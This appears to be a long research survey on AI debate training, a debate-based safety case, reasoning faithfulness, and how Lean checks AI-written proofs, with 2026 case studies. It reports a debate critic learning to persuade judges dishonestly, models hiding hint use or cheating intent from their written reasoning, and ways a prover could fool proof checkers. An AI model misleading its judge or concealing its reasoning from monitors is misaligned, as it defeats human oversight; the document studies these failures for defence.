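The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment pointed out real gaps in the solver's reasoning, but it also used tone and presentation to persuade the judge. In early trials without a length limit, it won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Some versions of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward depended on persuading the judge to reject them.

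A critic that lies may be acceptable for the researchers' purpose, because it can still do its job if the solver learns to write correct solutions that withstand attack. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty, and they keep only the solver's first answer when the system is in use. They still consider the critic's behaviour perhaps the most pressing limitation of the work.

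The critic's honesty matters much more for settling a dispute than for training a better solver. Someone who wants to know whether a particular solution is right would have to listen to a critic that has learned to object to everything. The experiment supports debate as a way to train better solvers, but it is much weaker evidence that the trained solver and critic would help a person decide a case.

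A further test suggests that persuading a judge of the truth is a separate skill from knowing it. The researchers trained the critic alone, using known answers. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too reluctant to change its verdict. Elasky and colleagues' condition that a judge must check objections for itself reflects the same difficulty.

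Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with those of similar experiments on easier problems, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* calls debate a promising way to train models and lists exploitation of the judge as an open problem. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of training works on questions without a checkable answer, which it is ultimately meant for.

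### From debate training to a safety case

In 2025 UK AISI set out what else would have to be true for debate training to produce a trustworthy system. It sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The imagined system does AI research inside the company that built it. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements.

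The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to the best possible play.
2. When both play that well, the system's answers are wrong at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time.
3. The fraction doesn't grow once the system is in use, because developers keep training it on debates about its current work.
4. In this setting, errors at that rate can't add up to unacceptable harm.

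"Honest" here means only that the system gives correct answers. The fourth claim is why the setting is so restricted, because occasional mistakes are tolerable only if a few of them can't do serious damage before the next round of training.

UK AISI's evidence for the first claim has a large gap. Training can only reinforce what a model tries, so a model that avoided certain good arguments would never learn to use them, and the developers might not notice. The sketch calls for a guarantee that this hasn't happened, but says nobody yet knows how to provide one. Even without such avoidance, training may settle on mediocre play.

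Kenton and colleagues' results illustrate how training can settle without the models playing well. They paired solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training. Until about 40 per cent of the way through, later solvers did better against a given critic, but after that neither side improved consistently. Training had apparently settled, yet the solver was still less accurate than training on known answers could make it, and the critic could learn to recognise correct solutions better than its behaviour in the debates suggested. The evidence is weaker still for prover-estimator debate, the form intended in the sketch. Guan and Hou saw almost no change in their prover's behaviour, and training their largest model, which is tiny by current standards, for 120 steps took four days.

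The second claim depends on two assumptions from the theory. The arguments must have stable decompositions, so that obfuscated arguments bring no advantage, and the human judgements at the bottom of those decompositions must be reliable enough. The size of $\varepsilon$ also matters. Kenton and colleagues' best debate-trained solver still got a quarter of new problems wrong. Many of those errors must reflect a lack of mathematical ability, but the sketch's definition of honesty counts them all.

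UK AISI proposes an additional check for the final paper. A version of the model debates whether the paper contains untrue claims, and the company uses the paper only if it passes several debates in a row. If a bad paper had a 20 per cent chance of passing each debate, it would pass five independent debates only about once in 3,000 times. But the debates wouldn't be independent if the same argument exploited a blind spot in the judge each time. A good paper with a 95 per cent chance of passing each debate would pass all five 77 per cent of the time.

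UK AISI says that nobody can yet make a strong case along these lines. Even a complete case would be about the system's general error rate. It would give people good reason to trust a typical answer, but two experts who disagreed about one conclusion in the paper would still have to examine that conclusion.

### Whether written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer

All of this training aims to produce reasoning that a reader can check. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish such reasoning from an account of how the model actually reached its answer, and note that a model can give either without the other. They suggest letting one model solve a problem in whatever way works best and training a second to turn the result into a readable justification. This loses nothing for a mathematical proof, which can be checked without knowing how it was found. The solver in Kenton and colleagues'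 experiment also worked privately before writing the solution that the judge and critic saw.

Some disputes are about a model's private reasoning itself, so it matters whether that reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain option, and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that prompted it.

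Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for stating an intention to cheat in its reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without stating the intention. A model can avoid such a penalty equally well by not cheating or by leaving the intention out of its reasoning, so fewer mentions of cheating after such training are poor evidence that the model cheats less.

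Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't solve the problem without it, because the model then has to write out the steps it needs. But in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning for overseeing models.

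Unfaithful reasoning affects disputes about a model's motives or methods, but not disputes over a proof or a failing input. For example, it affects disputes about whether a coding system solved the problem or only found a way to pass the tests.

Empirical research falls between the two. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* mentions an AI system that calculates statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then chooses the most surprising one to analyse. If there is no real effect in any of 200 subgroups, about ten will still appear significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The system could report one of them with correct data and arithmetic, and a judge who repeated the calculation would get the same result. The judge needs to know about the other 199 calculations, but the system's reasoning may not mention them, so the judge would need a record of every analysis the system ran.

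## Machine-checked proofs: what the check establishes

Proof assistants check every step of a proof by machine. A judge who could check every step would need no record of how the prover worked, because a proof is just as good however many other arguments its author tried first. A statistical result, by contrast, is weaker if the system that found it ran 199 other analyses first.

### How Lean checks a proof

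Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that computers do the checking. Even so, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and has about 500,000 lines. In 2026 AI systems began producing much longer formal proofs in days.

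A theorem in Lean begins with a formal statement, the exact claim in Lean's language. The statement uses definitions, many of them from Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. The prover writes a proof, usually as a series of short commands, and Lean expands these into an argument with every step spelled out. A comparatively small program called the kernel checks the expanded argument.

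In Lean, a proof of "if $A$, then $B$" is a function that turns any proof of $A$ into a proof of $B$. Suppose the prover has three proofs: $f$ proves "if $A$, then $B$", $g$ proves "if $B$, then $C$", and $h$ proves $A$. Then $g(f(h))$ is a proof of $C$. To check it, the kernel confirms that $f$ takes a proof of $A$ and that $h$ is one, so $f(h)$ is a proof of $B$, which is what $g$ takes. If the prover had written $g(h)$, the kernel would have rejected it, because $h$ proves $A$ rather than $B$. The check does not depend on whether $A$ concerns prime numbers or fluid flow.

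Debate handles long proofs badly, but the kernel checks every step, so it rejects even an obfuscated argument if any step is wrong. A longer proof only takes more computing time, and usually not much. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a checker called con-leche went through the roughly 1.5 million definitions and theorems behind a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

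The prover's honesty matters little because Lean's kernel checks only the finished proof. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes the software that builds proofs as untrusted by design. The check doesn't depend on that software, or the AI system using it, being free of mistakes.

Machine checking is sound but not complete. A true claim can't pass if nobody can write a formal proof of it, and a checker may be unable to process a good proof. Two checkers bundled with Lean couldn't process the Riemann proof because they were older versions that didn't support one of its definitions.

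When a kernel accepts a proof, someone still has to check that what it proves is the theorem people care about. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard, sets out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by AI.

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Buzzard gives a formal statement that looks like this theorem:

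$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}, \quad n \ge 3 \;\rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

The statement is false because the natural numbers $\mathbb{N}$ in Lean include zero, so $a = b = c = 0$ and $n = 3$ is a counterexample, since $0 + 0 = 0$. Lean still accepts the statement as a meaningful claim because a false claim can be well formed. Requiring $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be nonzero fixes the statement.

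This mistake would soon come to light, because no proof of the statement would compile. The greater danger is a statement that misrepresents the intended theorem but is true and easy to prove. Karazoupis (2026) built one deliberately in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The Goldbach conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis instead required that the sum of two primes minus the even number equal 0. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore pass as a solution for 20, because $3 + 3 - 20$ equals 0, and they pass for every other even number from 6 upwards. The proof correctly passed all six kernel checks he ran, since the statement is true, but the statement isn't the Goldbach conjecture.

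Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this specification risk and say it remains the human's responsibility. A mathematician who knows Lean can easily read two lines, but some claims take far more to state. The Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on concepts that Mathlib doesn't yet define. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed formal statement of the conjecture needed over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, without any attempt at a proof.

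The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. The file that states the theorem draws on over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. Buzzard estimated that about 5,600 of those lines are crucial to the statement's meaning because they contain the definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully.

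Buzzard says the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definitions had left out a group, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and no proof would compile, as with the false version of Fermat's theorem. The proof is therefore good evidence that nothing was omitted, but weaker evidence that the definitions aren't too broad, because adding extra groups to the list makes it easier to prove that the list is complete.

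Sometimes the Lean code doesn't contain the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code never states the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, without restrictions, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries.

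The 38 main theorems may still be true, and OpenAI never said that the code proved them. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some of the formal proofs were incomplete. But a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that its main result has been checked. The other 250 or so can't be assumed to pass either, because nobody had yet asked all four questions about many of the papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

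Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a correct formal proof of a correct formal statement may still leave the accompanying paper unchecked, because the AI system that translates the paper's argument into Lean can change it.

### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean project means running the prover's commands, building the full proofs and passing them to the kernel. A project that doesn't compile hasn't proved anything yet. Anyone can check whether a project compiles, but doing so may require a very large computer.

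In September 2026 Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, largely autonomously, and it is 13 million lines long and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, but it relied on a large body of earlier work that Claude also had to prove.

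Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the code. He put it in a sandbox (an isolated part of the computer), because AI-generated code can in theory do anything when it runs, including delete files. His machine quickly ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled, taking nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib (*FLT*, 2026).

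An independent check is weaker if it runs on the prover's computer, but other people can remove this weakness by repeating the check on other computers. Dozens of people did this for the Riemann proof within about a day, and all obtained the same exported file, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Does the code prove the stated theorem?

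Lean code can compile without proving the theorem it seems to prove. The placeholder `sorry` lets people leave a gap in a proof and return to it later. The editor shows blue tick marks beside a finished theorem even if an earlier result it depends on contains such a gap. A project can also add its own axioms, so someone can add the theorem itself as an axiom and then prove it in one line.

Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, which exposes both tricks. A normal proof uses at most three standard axioms, and a gap appears in the list as an extra entry. The list also exposed a joke "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that received the tick marks because of a bug in Lean's text-handling code (Ilunga, 2026, *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*).

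A deceptive prover could change what the statement means. Lean lets libraries define new notation, so a line that looks like Fermat's theorem could stand for something trivial. A tool called Comparator guards against this. The judge, or someone the judge trusts, writes the statement in a separate file that uses only trusted libraries and leaves the proof blank. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool builds this file and the prover's file separately in a sandbox. It then checks that the two theorem statements and every definition they use match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. For Anthropic's Fermat proof, the trusted statement was the one in Mathlib.

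Comparator can't detect that a judge has asked the wrong question. Suppose the trusted file requires the prover to supply a statement $X$ and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when $X$ is. The judge expects $X$ to be "true" or "false", but the prover can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself as $X$, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator accepts this proof, so its documentation calls for an additional check of such answers, possibly by a person.

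*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with proofs that may be actively malicious, and recommends Comparator for both. The table summarises the levels of checking it describes.

| Check | What it adds | What the judge still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue tick marks | Catches gaps in this theorem's own proof | The statement, the honesty of the libraries' authors, and all axioms |
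| List of axioms | Catches gaps in earlier results, and added axioms | The statement and the honesty of the libraries' authors |
| Replaying the stored proofs through the kernel | Catches theorems that bypassed the kernel | The statement, and that no library author is very cunningly malicious |
| Comparator with other checkers | Catches deliberate deception, and bugs that the checkers don't all share | The statement in the trusted file, the sandbox, Comparator itself and Lean's logic |

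The statement appears in every row of the last column.

### Does the proof exploit a fault in the kernel?

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a bogus disproof, produced with AI assistance. It contained no gaps, and Lean's kernel, which had a bug, accepted it.

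The bug was in how the kernel handled types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a family tree in which each person comes with a list of smaller family trees. The kernel rewrites such a definition in a simpler form and checks the simpler form. The outer type, here the list, takes a parameter that specifies what it contains. If the outer type's definition never used one of its parameters, that parameter disappeared in the rewriting, and the kernel never checked what the prover had put there. A prover could hide a malformed expression there and get the kernel to accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any claim follows, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

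Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because Lean checks the expression before it reaches the kernel. The disproof used a program that sent its definition directly to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers produced a fix within an hour. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the kernel's code, not in the logical theory behind it.

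The usual protection against such bugs is to run the proof through a second checker written by someone else. Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda did check the spot that the kernel missed, but a different bug in the old version let the hidden expression through. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, so a current copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

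In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) takes this as evidence that second checkers are of little use. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed, and he compares using one to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He would rather make the kernel smaller. Some other proof assistants build features such as self-referring types from a few basic principles outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction.

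His argument for small kernels is strong because the bug was in exactly such a feature. But new evidence against his claim about second checkers appeared two days later, when de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Selsam was deliberately looking for mistakes, not checking proofs that anyone had offered as genuine, but the result shows that a second checker can catch what the first one misses. This works only if the two checkers don't have the same mistakes. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

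In October 2026 Lean began to include four additional checkers and a single command that runs them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them is con-leche, which Claude wrote under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, but if it missed an error there, that alone would not be enough to make con-leche accept a false theorem. Con-leche would also have to contain a real fault that the theorem exploited. Faults could also lie in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program. To guard against those, Breitner used AI to translate the code into another language, and then proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure.

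External checkers may not keep up with the size of AI-written proofs. De Moura mentions one project with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion, and says the current way of running external checkers doesn't scale to projects this large.

A prover rewarded for passing Lean has the same incentive to exploit its checker as a model trained on a judge's verdicts has to exploit the judge. AI systems have become very good at finding bugs in proof-checking kernels, but Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit one unprompted. Developers can repair a known fault in a kernel faster than anyone can correct a human judge's blind spot, and they can then recheck every old proof.

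### From the proof to the statement

When a proof has passed the last three tests, a judge no longer has to understand the argument or trust the prover's competence or good faith. The judge still has to trust that a few checking programs don't share a fault. That assumption is the same for every theorem, and there is more reason to accept it each time people check a proof or an attack fails. The only remaining question specific to the dispute is whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean.

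How much a machine check helps depends on who wrote the definitions. The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable case because its formal statement is a few lines long and was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it before the proof existed. Nobody has to read the proof's 175,187 files to know that the hypothesis is true. The classification of finite simple groups is less favourable because a judge has to rely on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Reading them is far less work than reading the proof, but human judges make mistakes in this kind of work.

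Disputes about a formal statement are well suited to debate, because a rival who finds a wrong definition can often demonstrate the error with a single example, as with a bug in code. If a definition implies that 3 and 3 add up to 20, anyone can check that it is wrong.

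## Case reports: disputes over AI mathematics in 2026

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that one of the company's models had found. The conjecture is about maps defined by polynomials, which send each point of a space to another point. Under the conjecture, if a determinant calculated from the map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, then a second polynomial map undoes the first. A reader can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which makes it impossible to undo. Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the result by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

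This counterexample was short enough to check directly, so nobody had to rely on a formal statement or know how the model had found it. The year's other disputes were about much longer arguments, most of which came with Lean code.

### The Connes rigidity conjecture

On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), which included a disproof of a 1982 conjecture by Alain Connes about groups. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and reverse, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can build an object called a group von Neumann algebra from any group. Different groups can have the same algebra, but Connes conjectured that a group never shares its algebra with a different group if it meets two technical conditions, infinite conjugacy classes and property (T).

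Shuoxing Zhou describes OpenAI's construction in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (2026). The construction combines a fixed group with an extra part that comes in two versions, which differ roughly like two ways of adding two-bit numbers. Without carrying, any number added to itself gives 0, but with carrying, and dropping anything beyond the second bit, 1 + 1 = 2 and it takes four 1s to get back to 0. Both versions give the same algebra because the algebra depends on how the fixed group moves the points of a related space, not on how those points add up. The two groups are still different, because only one contains an operation that must be repeated exactly four times to get back to the start.

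In an abstract that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon on 13 September, J. L. Nielsen calls the disproof "invalid" and concludes that "The conjecture remains open". Nielsen reports tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code, finding two independent faults, and formalising both in Lean without errors or gaps.

Lean can't accept both a theorem and its negation unless its kernel has a fault. If both sides' code compiles, Nielsen's theorems can't contradict OpenAI's, so the disagreement must be about what the formal objects represent. Someone has to read the definitions to settle that, because compiling the code again doesn't check what they represent.

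Zhou's paper contains a separate counterexample, which gives another way to check whether the conjecture is true. Zhou found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary proof by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement. In this version, the two parts of the group stay the same and only the way one acts on the other changes. The proof is about 20 pages of ordinary mathematical prose, with selected parts checked in Lean. Zhou thanks several mathematicians for their comments, including Cyril Houdayer, who had formulated a narrower version of the conjecture that neither counterexample affects.

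Zhou doesn't discuss Nielsen's objections, but describes OpenAI's groups as satisfying both of Connes' conditions. If Zhou's own proof is right, the conjecture is false whether or not Nielsen is right about OpenAI's code. *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, Weisstein's entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, lists the conjecture as disproved.

### Navier–Stokes: the theorem and the written proof

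The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for determining whether a smooth flow can break down. In September OpenAI announced that it can. The accompanying Lean code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, proves two of the alternatives in the institute's problem description. In both, for every positive viscosity (a fluid's resistance to flowing), there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. One theorem covers infinite space, where the solution's energy must also stay bounded, and the other covers space that repeats periodically.

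Bastounis and colleagues object that the Lean check doesn't show that OpenAI's written proof is right, because the Lean proof is a different one. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they take no position on whether the written proof contains an error.

One of their examples is a lemma about the solution of an equation. The paper bounds the solution's first $m$ derivatives using $m+4$ derivatives of the function on the other side of the equation, but the closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$. So Lean has checked a weaker claim than the one in the paper. The paper's claim is still correct, and its argument is short. It writes the function as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers $k$. Solving the equation multiplies each wave by at most a constant times $1+|k|$, while the four extra derivatives divide it by $(1+|k|)^4$. The remaining terms are no larger than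 a constant times

$$(1+|k|)^{-3},$$

and their sum is finite because, in two dimensions, any power beyond 2 is enough. This mismatch is therefore only a difference in method.

Their other example, a bound involving the fluid's pressure, is harder to assess. The Lean version depends on an additional quantity, and neither bound obviously implies the other. The written proof cites a published theorem, but the Lean proof uses an easier fact instead, perhaps because the AI system would otherwise have had to prove the theorem in Lean first.

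Such differences arise because the system keeps revising its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards it for staying close to the original proof. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave a chatbot an incorrect proof, which factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked it to translate this into Lean. The chatbot instead wrote a correct proof using the right factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted it.

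OpenAI describes its code as formalising "the results presented in" its papers. This is true of the main theorems, but a reader could easily take the description to cover every lemma. Mathematicians who use one of the lemmas in their own work may therefore be relying on a bound that Lean never checked. Bastounis and colleagues describe checking for such mismatches by hand as delicate and very time-consuming, but when they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages, it took just over three minutes to identify the mismatch and point to the relevant lines.

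### Can any program translate mathematics faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematical writing faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook that gives a polynomial equation involving a number $n$ and several other unknowns. The book defines $n_e$ as the smallest $n$ for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets $r = 1/(n_e+1)$, and remarks that

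$$(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1.$$

The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if $n_e$ exists. No program can determine for every such equation whether $n_e$ exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem.

Lean wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. For example, the equation $x_1 + x_2 = n$ has a solution for every $n$, namely $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$, so $n_e$ doesn't exist. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for an empty set. A translation that uses this function sets $r = 1$ and compiles, although the original remark is meaningless.

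This is a weak reason to doubt the translation of any particular paper, because a method can fail on some texts and still work on the ones people care about. A cautious translator could also require a proof that $n_e$ exists before continuing. It would then never mistranslate a remark of this kind, but it would reject some meaningful ones, making it sound but incomplete. That precaution wouldn't prevent a misreading. If a translator replaced "odd" with "prime" in the sentence "there are infinitely many odd numbers", Lean would still accept a proof of the new sentence.

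In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users soon objected. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results the system had proved from an algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

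### The quarrel over credit

The Navier–Stokes announcement also started a dispute that examining the proof could not settle. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI began working on the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denied this. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* describes a clash among elite mathematicians.

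A Lean proof is valid whoever had the idea for it, so it can't show whose idea it was. The evidence would have to come from dated drafts, messages, and records of what OpenAI's staff knew and what they gave the model. OpenAI holds many of those records. The Connes case didn't lead to a similar quarrel between Zhou and OpenAI. Zhou's paper gives the date of the preliminary manuscript, and OpenAI's acknowledgements record that the two worked independently.

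### Papers that claim more than Lean checked

Four days after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October, Gavin Leech, Lucca Fraser and Peli Grietzer examined them in *On mass-produced math* (2026). They counted 372 problems. OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63 per cent of these and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

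By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. That is under 5 per cent of the 372, and Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal for research at this level. But four days is far too short for specialists to read hundreds of papers, so this figure is weak evidence of how many errors remained. If a result has a complete Lean proof and the formal statement is right, the theorem holds even if the written argument contains a mistake. For the 58 per cent of results without such a proof, people or AI systems had to find any mistakes by reading.

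Six OpenAI papers dated 4 December disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing an exotic sphere, a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one such sphere, while the papers also claim that there are infinitely many. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but a reader who doubts that there are infinitely many has to examine the papers.

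### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs every year and nearly all are wrong. On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing a proof he had found with Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. There was no paper to read, and Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

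Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT and then Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled the proof's code. Others compiled it with independent versions of Lean, in case the usual one had a bug, and compared the code's definitions with those in Mathlib. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. They certified the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, which is narrower than the generalised version that Alpöge had announced.

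This dispute was simpler than the one over Navier–Stokes because there was no paper whose argument the code could differ from. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, so it wasn't in doubt.

*The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) recounts that Jennifer Nielsen claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw on the day of the announcement. Two days after the Lean community's statement, she linked to a preprint of her own and wrote that the code "does not prove Riemann". Accounts with well over 100,000 followers repeated her claims, although Singal reports that experts had found no problem with the proof.

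After the checks succeeded, such an objection could be right only if there was a mistake in a definition that number theorists had already vetted, or a fault shared by several separately written checkers. A critic who found either could easily demonstrate it by giving an example that the definition gets wrong or a false statement that the checkers accept. Describing what seems wrong with a long stretch of code does not show that either problem exists.

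On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, several readers had told Vakil about problems they had found with the help of various AI models.

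Those problems affect only whether Masullo's argument supports the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, not the hypothesis itself, which the Lean proof establishes. AI critics that point to particular gaps could save specialists months of reading, but someone still has to confirm that each reported gap is real.

### Why some arguments ended sooner than others

The table compares the disputes by what a doubtful reader could do.

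| Dispute | How to check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | Calculate with the polynomials | Verified by the next morning |
| Truth of the Riemann hypothesis | Rerun the Lean check | Confirmed in a day, though some people kept objecting |
| Meta's textbook translations | Compare statements with the books | Lean users soon found serious errors |
| Connes' conjecture | Read OpenAI's definitions, or Zhou's separate proof | Zhou's paper also disproves it, but Nielsen's objection was still circulating six weeks after OpenAI's announcement |
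| OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof | Compare it with the Lean proof, or read it as a proof in its own right | Two mismatches found, neither shown to be an error in the paper |
| Credit for Navier–Stokes | Examine drafts, messages and company records | Allegation and denial |

The length of a proof had little to do with how long people argued about it. Alpöge's code was about 460 times as long as the code that Nielsen examined in the Connes case. It helped that people had agreed on a short formal statement before the proof existed. If the same party supplies both the proof and the definitions, as OpenAI did for its Connes groups, a critic can accept Lean's check of the proof and still dispute the result.

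Specific objections also helped. McCarthy and Nugent, like Bastounis and colleagues, could point to particular statements that anyone with the right background could examine. An objection based on a reading of 37,000 lines is easy to make but takes a lot of work to answer, because a specialist may have to retrace the whole reading. An independent proof such as Zhou's can show more quickly whether the conclusion is true, although it doesn't show whether the objection was right.

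Expert confirmation didn't end the argument for everyone. People who can't run Lean or read its output have to decide whether to believe one group's statement or someone else's preprint, so for them a certificate works much like any other expert opinion.

### Does a proof have to be understood?

Some mathematicians and philosophers raise a related objection on behalf of experts. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. Traditionally, people don't have to take anyone's word for a theorem, because they can in principle go through the proof themselves. That isn't realistic for the Riemann proof, which is 250,000 pages long. At ten pages a day, which is fast for research mathematics, reading it would take 68 years.

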